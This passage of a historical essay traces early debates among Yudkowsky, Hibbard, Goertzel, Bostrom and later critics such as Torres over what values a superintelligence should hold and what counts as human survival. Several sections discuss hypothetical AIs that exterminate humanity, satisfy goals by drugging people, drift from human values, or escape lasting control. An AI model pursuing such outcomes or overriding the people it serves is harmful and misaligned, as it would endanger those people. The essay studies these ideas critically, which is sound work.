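He also thought that the AIs' owners, rather than their programmers, would choose the AIs' values. The dangerous AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars. Companies would design them to seek profit, and governments would design them to seek political and military power. He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to win regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

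The Institute had little faith in regulation. *Creating Friendly AI* predicted that any regulations Congress passed would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky trusted instead that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to cope with the problem. After Hibbard posted his critique to SL4, the Institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. The request was reasonable, but the Institute's assumption was no safer than Hibbard's, because bright people can be careless about what they build, as Yudkowsky later said he had been.

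Yudkowsky's best-known reply to Hibbard, in the 2004 essay, was that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes Hibbard's protest that a machine better than humans at reading expressions would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Hibbard may have been right about the pictures, but a machine that recognised happiness perfectly could still produce it by drugging everyone, because his proposal protects only one of the things people want.

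None of this addresses Hibbard's point about who would own the computers. He also accused the Institute of contempt for ordinary people and for democracy. Extrapolated volition would take everyone's wishes into account, but nobody would get to vote on whether to launch it.

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, gave human survival less weight than either of them. He rejected happiness as the only goal because a universe of nothing but endless pleasure might contain no minds or lives as we know them. He added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But he admitted that an AI pursuing only happiness and growth would probably not keep humans, who are "begging to be transcended". So he added choice, and called the result "Voluntary Joyous Growth".

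An AI can't always maximise three things at once, so it has to weigh them against one another. In symbols, with weights *a*, *b* and *c*, it would maximise:

*a* × happiness + *b* × growth + *c* × choice

Goertzel valued happiness, growth and choice. Humans' wish to go on living falls under choice, but a large enough gain in happiness and growth could outweigh it. When two beings' choices conflicted, he would favor the choice that led to more happiness and growth in the universe, which would often be the superintelligence's. He considered putting choice first and using happiness and growth only to settle conflicts, but rejected this because people might then choose to play video games alone forever, unhappy and learning nothing.

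Goertzel did not know whether humanity's survival was "best" in a general sense, although he was strongly biased in its favour and would never act against his own species. In a passage he called intentionally outrageous, he saw beauty in a species that recognises its time has come and ends itself gracefully. He had criticised the Extropians in 2000 for neglecting compassion, so it is surprising that four years later he gave ordinary humans a weaker claim than Yudkowsky did.

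His main complaint about Friendly AI was that it would not last. He expected an AI that kept rewriting itself to lose anything as messy as human values, whereas a simple principle in harmony with the way the universe develops might survive. One argument against this is Yudkowsky's reply to den Otter in 2000 that a mind judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. An AI with complicated goals may find them hard to copy correctly, but those goals give it a strong reason to try.

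### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his earlier mistakes. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls that in 2000 he thought he had proved that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and presumably did not want to die. Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for something Atkins would regret supporting.

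This small doubt ruins the calculation that had let Yudkowsky ignore the possibility that nothing is objectively worth doing. He had given every action a value of zero in that case. If people still have wishes, the value of an action *A* is instead:

*p* × *V*₁(*A*) + (1 − *p*) × *V*₂(*A*)

Here *p* is the probability that there is an objective morality, *V*₁ is the action's value if there is one, and *V*₂ is its value according to people's own wishes if there is not. Killing everyone has a very low *V*₂, so the second case no longer cancels out. A project that serves an objective morality slightly less well may be the better choice if it also keeps people alive when there is no such morality.

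According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Friendly AI was at first only Yudkowsky's contingency plan for an unlikely event. Having a fallback let him raise his estimate of the chance that he had been wrong from 10 per cent to 20 per cent and so on, without admitting a large mistake. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traces the real break to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, which led him to the general idea of an "optimization process". This is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes, as both evolution and human planning do. Such a process will steer towards whatever goal it has, good or bad.

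According to his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky realized in late 2002 that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including "computers without programs to run". In 1998 he could accept human extinction if humanity died creating something greater, but this design would have produced nothing that anybody could call greater.

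Yudkowsky warned that he could not bear to reread his old writing and was unsure of the order of events, and he does seem to have misremembered some of it. He recalls that he first considered what morality to give an AI, in case there was no objective one, when he had the thought about Atkins. But the Institute did not exist until the summer of 2000, and on 26 March he had already told den Otter that he had to prepare for that case and would use altruism. He also says that in 2001 he had not yet admitted any important mistake, but a note in *Creating Friendly AI* mentions his "transition from objective morality to Friendliness". Late 2002 is also too late for the change of aim, since he had told Leitl that June that the AI would belong to humanity. That autumn he learned how easily a project with good aims could kill everyone.

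The corrected dates make the list look more important than it does in his own account. His first clear concession came during a dispute there, eight days after den Otter had asked for evidence of objective morality. He did not say that den Otter had persuaded him, and the timing may be a coincidence. Bostrom's arguments of December 1998 had led to no visible concession on this point for more than a year.

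Some of those arguments nevertheless reappear in the later work. Bostrom had said that people need not spell out their whole morality, because a superintelligence could work out what they meant, and that they should be able to overrule its other rules democratically. Extrapolated volition relies on the first idea, and Yudkowsky expected it to turn into direct voting once people were wise enough. Dan Fabulich had told Yudkowsky in 1999 that his own subjective goals were very real to him. Yudkowsky recalled having a similar doubt in 2000, though he may have reached it independently. He also reused his own argument that programmers would get the values wrong. He had once used it against Bostrom, and now directed it at anyone who wanted to give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles".

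Yudkowsky did not credit the SL4 mailing list in his own accounts of how his views changed. In 2001 he wrote that he had left his old position after realising that even an objective morality might need some starting content from the programmers. In 2004 he said that he had begun thinking about volition after reading *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan. In 2008 he named a funder and an unfinished story as influences. These accounts are compatible because they concern different steps, but he also said that he gave ground only grudgingly, so he may not have noticed who was influencing him. Goertzel, by contrast, named several SL4 members whose ideas he had used, and built part of his essay around a proposal by Rafal Smigrodzki.

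Fear of nanotechnology is a weak explanation for the change, because Yudkowsky already had that fear in 1998, when he was still willing to let a superintelligence exterminate humanity. At that time, it mainly gave him a reason to hurry. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he still believed that nothing could corrupt the Singularity itself.

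None of Yudkowsky's accounts suggests that his aims for AI changed because of Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which appeared in *Wired* in the spring of 2000, at about the right time to have influenced him. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might end the human race, and wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. Yudkowsky answered such proposals with his usual arguments that bans do not work, and the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* lists the policy of relinquishment with a minus sign beside it.

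Yudkowsky's work on design is a better-supported explanation. Once he tried to specify what an AI should do if there was no moral truth to find, he could no longer leave the answer to the AI and had to look at what humans value and how they come to value it. In 2008 he thought that doing this work had mattered more than his reasons for starting it. But some of the earliest surviving work is in his replies to den Otter, who would not accept that a superintelligence would simply find out what was right. Yudkowsky probably took up the problem partly because of the list, even if he worked out most of the answer elsewhere.

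## What counts as human survival

"Defend humans", the first aim on Yudkowsky's list of May 2004, can mean at least three things: that the people now alive should go on living; that the biological species should continue, whoever belongs to it; or that descendants of some kind, perhaps machines, should carry on what people value, such as friendship, curiosity and fun.

Suppose that uploading becomes safe, and that over fifty years all eight billion people freely choose it. They stop having biological children, and eventually no human body is left, so the species has died out. The people have survived if an upload is the same person as the original, but not if it is only a copy, and transhumanists disagreed about which it is. Either way, the uploads may still love their friends and enjoy music, so what people value could outlast both the species and the original people.

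### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Uploaded minds are intelligent and come from Earth, so by this definition all humans could be uploaded, leaving no biological humans, without an existential disaster.

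Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumans exist but achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, for instance because one selfish upload takes over and stops everyone else from uploading. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value.

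The crunch is the strangest of these from the point of view of ordinary humans. If a stable world government permanently stopped technological progress, people might live contentedly as they are for a million years, and Bostrom would still count it as a disaster. He objected that nobody could ever become anything else, though he didn't mind anyone staying human. But under the definition, the continued existence of ordinary humans matters only as a stage on the way to something better, much as it did in More's Principles.

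The definition's implications are less clear for machines that kill everyone. Bostrom uses an example that Yudkowsky had also discussed, an AI that turns the Solar System into a calculator. He lists this as a bang even though the calculator is intelligent and comes from Earth, so he evidently does not count every intelligent machine as a successor to humanity. Yet in a footnote he allows that a superintelligence might count as "some form of posthumanity". If such a machine killed everyone and then led a rich life, the outcome would be a disaster, a "shriek", only if it fell far short of what is desirable. Bostrom admits that people cannot identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

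He did consider whether a desirable future must include as many presently living people as possible, since many of them very much want not to die. If so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be an existential disaster, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies had kept people from being lost in the meantime. The 150,000 deaths a day would be part of a disaster already under way. But he said this premise raised a profound problem about value, which he left unresolved.

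Bostrom's paper ends with a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. A future in which posthumans flourish after killing everybody who declined to join them might count as okay under this rule. Bostrom classifies genocide separately from existential risks, as terminal for its victims but local in scope. He said that morality has other objectives, and he wanted the rule only to help people set priorities.

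Bostrom's 2005 essay on transhumanist values protects ordinary humans much better. He imagined painlessly killing all six billion people and immediately replacing them with six billion others very like them. The species and everything it values would continue, but he thought people should strongly resist the exchange because six billion would die against their will. He also held that everyone should have the chance to become posthuman and the freedom to stay as they were. However, he allowed that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. His position therefore protects the people now alive and their choices, but doesn't support keeping the species going after them.

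The table applies the three meanings and the 2002 definition to five outcomes.

| Outcome | People now alive | The species | What people value | Existential disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads willingly | Survive, if an upload is the same person | Ends | Survives | No |
| Similar humans replace everyone | Die | Continues | Survives | Only if the future must include present people |
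| Technology stops for good | Die of old age | Continues | Partly survives | Yes |
| Machines kill everyone, then lead rich lives | Die | Ends | Largely survives | Only if the future must include present people |
| A calculating machine kills everyone | Die | Ends | Lost | Yes |

### Torres's charge

The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to work on the ethics of the far future and is now one of that field's harshest critics, thinks talk of saving "humanity" has misled the public. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now runs the former Singularity Institute, call for a halt to building superintelligence. Torres calls it "terminal extinction" when our species dies out, and "final extinction" when it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants.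 Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction.

In a journal article of the same year, Torres points to the definitions behind this. Bostrom later used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction would be terrible while one of them is working to replace the species. Torres is right about this, and Moravec similarly described robots as "children". Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticises the same circle, and Torres cites it as one reason to doubt that AI threatens everyone's survival at all.

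Torres's own theory is hard to reconcile with the charge, though. In the article, Torres holds, with some qualifications, that human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that dying out involves, so the end of the species would not be bad if everybody freely decided not to have children. By that standard, a world in which everyone uploads willingly would be unobjectionable, at least if uploading does not kill. Torres has some sympathy with the view that our absence would be a further loss, but the objection to *forced* replacement, which Bostrom's essay also makes, does not depend on that view.

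The Truthdig article also claims that Yudkowsky and Soares want a superintelligence as quickly as possible. It cites a footnote in which their institute says it would be tragic if nobody built smarter-than-human systems "someday", and that humanity should do so "only once we know how to do so safely". The footnote does show that they do not want a permanent ban, despite what the book's title might suggest, but it hardly shows that they are in a hurry.

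### Yudkowsky on children, parks and sacrifice

Torres's longest quotation comes from *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, a conversation with the hosts and listeners of a cryptocurrency podcast. One host asked how humans might come to be living with a superintelligence in a hundred years. Yudkowsky said that if humans were alive at all, the superintelligences would be "quite nice to them". He had moral doubts about having human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared it to deliberately having a "very crippled child", but he saw the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. He then pictured "beings of light having lots of fun", and said people might be sentimental enough to clear all the humans off the Earth and leave it as a park.

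Torres reproduces most of this accurately, including the existing person's choice, but omits the superintelligences' kindness and Yudkowsky's remark that some of his friends "disagree with me so much about this point". The article then repeats the words about clearing the Earth without the "maybe" and the sentiment, which makes speculation about where people might live read like an order. Yudkowsky did not mention killing anyone, but someone who wanted to grow old at home would still have reason to ask whether they could stay on Earth.

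The remark about children supports Torres better. If existing people may stay human but nobody may have human children, the species gains no new members and eventually dies out through accidents. This could happen without anyone dying against their will. Bostrom's essay leaves the same outcome open, because he protects only people who already exist and prefers that future people be posthuman.

If people may have human children, on the other hand, it takes very few dissenters to keep the species going. Torres cites estimates that a population needs somewhere between 150 and 40,000 members to sustain itself. Even the higher figure is one person in 200,000 out of eight billion. Some of the dissenters' children would presumably upload, so suppose that each couple has *b* children and that a share *u* of each generation uploads before having any. The population holds steady or grows if:

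(*b* ÷ 2) × (1 − *u*) ≥ 1

Torres writes that our species will die out even if people can control the superintelligence they build. But if each couple had three children, the species would continue even if a third of every generation left it. For humans to die out, nearly everyone in every generation must want to leave the species, or somebody must stop the rest from staying or from having children. Yudkowsky's doubts about human children make the second possibility worth worrying about, but they don't amount to a plan to stop anyone.

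Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, for a series on how to "define and create a worthy successor" to humanity. Truthdig quotes an exchange in which Yudkowsky considers whether he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about "superintelligences who still care about each other", who are aware of the world and having fun. "I would ultimately make that trade-off," he says. Torres fairly reports that Yudkowsky denied anyone faces this choice, but then writes as if Yudkowsky had endorsed the sacrifice as part of a programme.

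Yudkowsky's answer revives the "Shiva-Singularity" of his *Singularitarian Principles*, but he now says what would make the successors worth having, whereas in 1999 he was ready to die for a good he could not describe. It also contradicts his reply to Bradbury in September 2001 that nobody gets to decide whether to sacrifice someone else's life. Truthdig reports that he told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism does not concern him: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." Together, these statements support Torres's claim that Yudkowsky does not value the species for its own sake, but not the claim that he is working for its disappearance. His warning that a superintelligence would kill everyone is still about people now alive, whatever he hopes their descendants will become.

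### Brennan's reply

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group this circle's beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL. It begins with transhumanism and extropianism and ends with effective altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible by careful reasoning, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres's earlier writing on the subject, Brennan grants that people in Silicon Valley who seem to disagree about everything often share premises, such as that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan thinks Torres writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and don't want posthumans.

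More, den Otter, Atkins and Bradbury disagreed about what counts as human survival. Yudkowsky blurred these differences in the podcast when he said that his happy future had been the point for "the whole old crew", meaning everyone who had been involved for a long time. Torres's quotation stops just before "the whole old crew".

Brennan also defends repugnant thought experiments, because moral philosophers have always tested principles against extreme cases and hardly any of them act on the results. That is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella. Brennan concedes, however, that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, and that this is what makes such reasoning dangerous. Bradbury's arithmetic about Afghanistan was an earlier example of how easily a thought experiment can become a proposal.

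Torres had called for people to slow or halt technological innovation and to give up trying to control nature. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care and to disabled people who need ventilators. This is a good question for anyone who puts the species first, because *Homo sapiens* survived for a very long time without ventilators while many of its members died young. Brennan acknowledges that Torres may not have meant the proposal so literally.

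Brennan thinks the quarrel is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". That leaves out the question of who gets to live in it. A person can find the posthuman future attractive and still want to know what happens to neighbours who would rather not take part, and to the children those neighbours hope to have. Brennan's essay doesn't address the charge about replacing the species, the part of Torres's case that the quotations support best.

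### The old list members in 2026

In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, another prominent Extropian, met online to argue about AI. The fullest account is Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who declares himself firmly pro-AI. It often attributes arguments to the "other participants" without naming them, and Sandberg's present position is hard to make out from it.

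More argued that people underrate the danger of *not* using AI, because ageing is on course to kill everyone now alive and AI might prevent it. The account also calls this an extinction, though in that sense an extinction would happen every century or so even if the species flourished forever. Yudkowsky replied that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies. Both men were talking about people now alive, so this part of their disagreement is mostly about probabilities. Bostrom's paper on timing, published the same year, weighs the danger More described against the one Yudkowsky described.

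More and Yudkowsky have partly swapped positions since 1999. Back then, More preferred improving humans to building independent AIs, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI as soon as possible. Now More stresses what AI could do for the dying, while the title of Faggella's interview with Yudkowsky presents human augmentation as the safer path. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky was sceptical of a suggestion in the debate that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. His scepticism is reasonably consistent with support for augmentation, since making people smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence is a different plan from connecting them to one.

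Yudkowsky also proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the result a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war. In 2002 Bostrom had defended pre-emptive force against a country that insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without controls. He wanted no more force than necessary and suggested compensating the country's people. The others in the debate preferred several imperfect layers of protection, including a "technological immune system" of vaccines and defensive software. Vita-More told her old friends, "We're not aligned," but she did not seem to regard the disagreement as a catastrophe.

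Goertzel remains the most cheerful of the people who argued on SL4. He told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that one group on the extropians list had expected slightly improved humans to stay in charge, while perhaps a tenth of the members, including him and Yudkowsky, thought human intelligence was far below the limit. He expects AI of human ability around 2029 and something far beyond it within six to twelve months. When asked for the probability of doom, he said π per cent, explaining that nobody can calculate it and that pi is a nice number.

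In 2004 Goertzel doubted that anything as messy as human values would survive in a mind that kept rewriting itself. He now thinks that people can build an AI to care for humans and other sentient beings, and that it will probably keep doing so. He has worked out a mathematical argument for this, but it applies to a mind with very large resources, which can simulate the effects of a change before making it. He has found no such argument for the first systems of roughly human ability, even though he considers the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the most dangerous period. He also has not been able to convince himself that an AI that "starts out an asshole" would turn kind.

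### Recent arguments about successors

The writer in Mindplex urges people to think of AIs as "our mind children" and as part of humanity. Both the argument and the phrase are Moravec's, and Fernhout's reply to Moravec still applies. The writer also hopes for peaceful coexistence through trade and concessions, as More did, but this offers little to people with nothing to trade.

Goertzel has a stronger version of the point about inheritance. Yudkowsky used to argue that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel answers that nobody picks minds at random, since people are "seeding a very specific mind out of our own goals and our own culture". He compares this to raising his own children, who are not random either. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, cultural inheritance by machines was mainly a prediction. Language models now inherit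 human culture quite literally, by learning from an enormous body of human writing.

Yudkowsky granted part of this in the *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*. An AI that predicts what people will say must know something about what they value. But he said that this knowledge is not a separate, labelled part of the machine, and that nobody knows how to make it guide the machine's plans. Bostrom had drawn the same distinction between knowing and caring in 1998. Yudkowsky added an account of where the difficulty lies in existing systems. One commenter below the transcript disagreed, arguing that when a language model plays a humane character, its understanding of humaneness does guide what it does. The same commenter likened the procedure to crude brain surgery on superhuman patients, and feared what would happen once the patients became surgeons.

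*Varieties of Doom*, a newer essay on LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence whose mind came together from parts, as human minds and groups do, may treat other such minds as something like near relatives if it can talk to them. This is a possible reason for Michael Lorrey's hope that advanced beings would come to regard simpler ones as "human". The essay admits that this guarantees nothing, since humans are often not nice to one another.

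Truthdig quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares lasting control of a self-rewriting AI to perpetual motion, because someone would have to guarantee the safety of every new version forever. Den Otter said much the same about the Sysop in 2000. The answer about a falling yearly risk applies here too. Torres adds that posthuman descendants would be in as much danger as we are. If so, they might not last long enough to carry anything on, as Fernhout had feared.

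These arguments mostly concern whether successors would be kind, good or durable. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* proposes doing without successors. The contributor argues that changing the genes people pass on could produce "many genius humans", who would be much safer than an alien supergenius and could deliver most of the benefits people hope for from AI. The idea resembles More's old preference for becoming something better, and it would keep both the species and much of what it values. But these genetic changes would improve the next generation, not people already alive. More would not become something better himself, and he would not live to see what the geniuses did unless they cured ageing in time.
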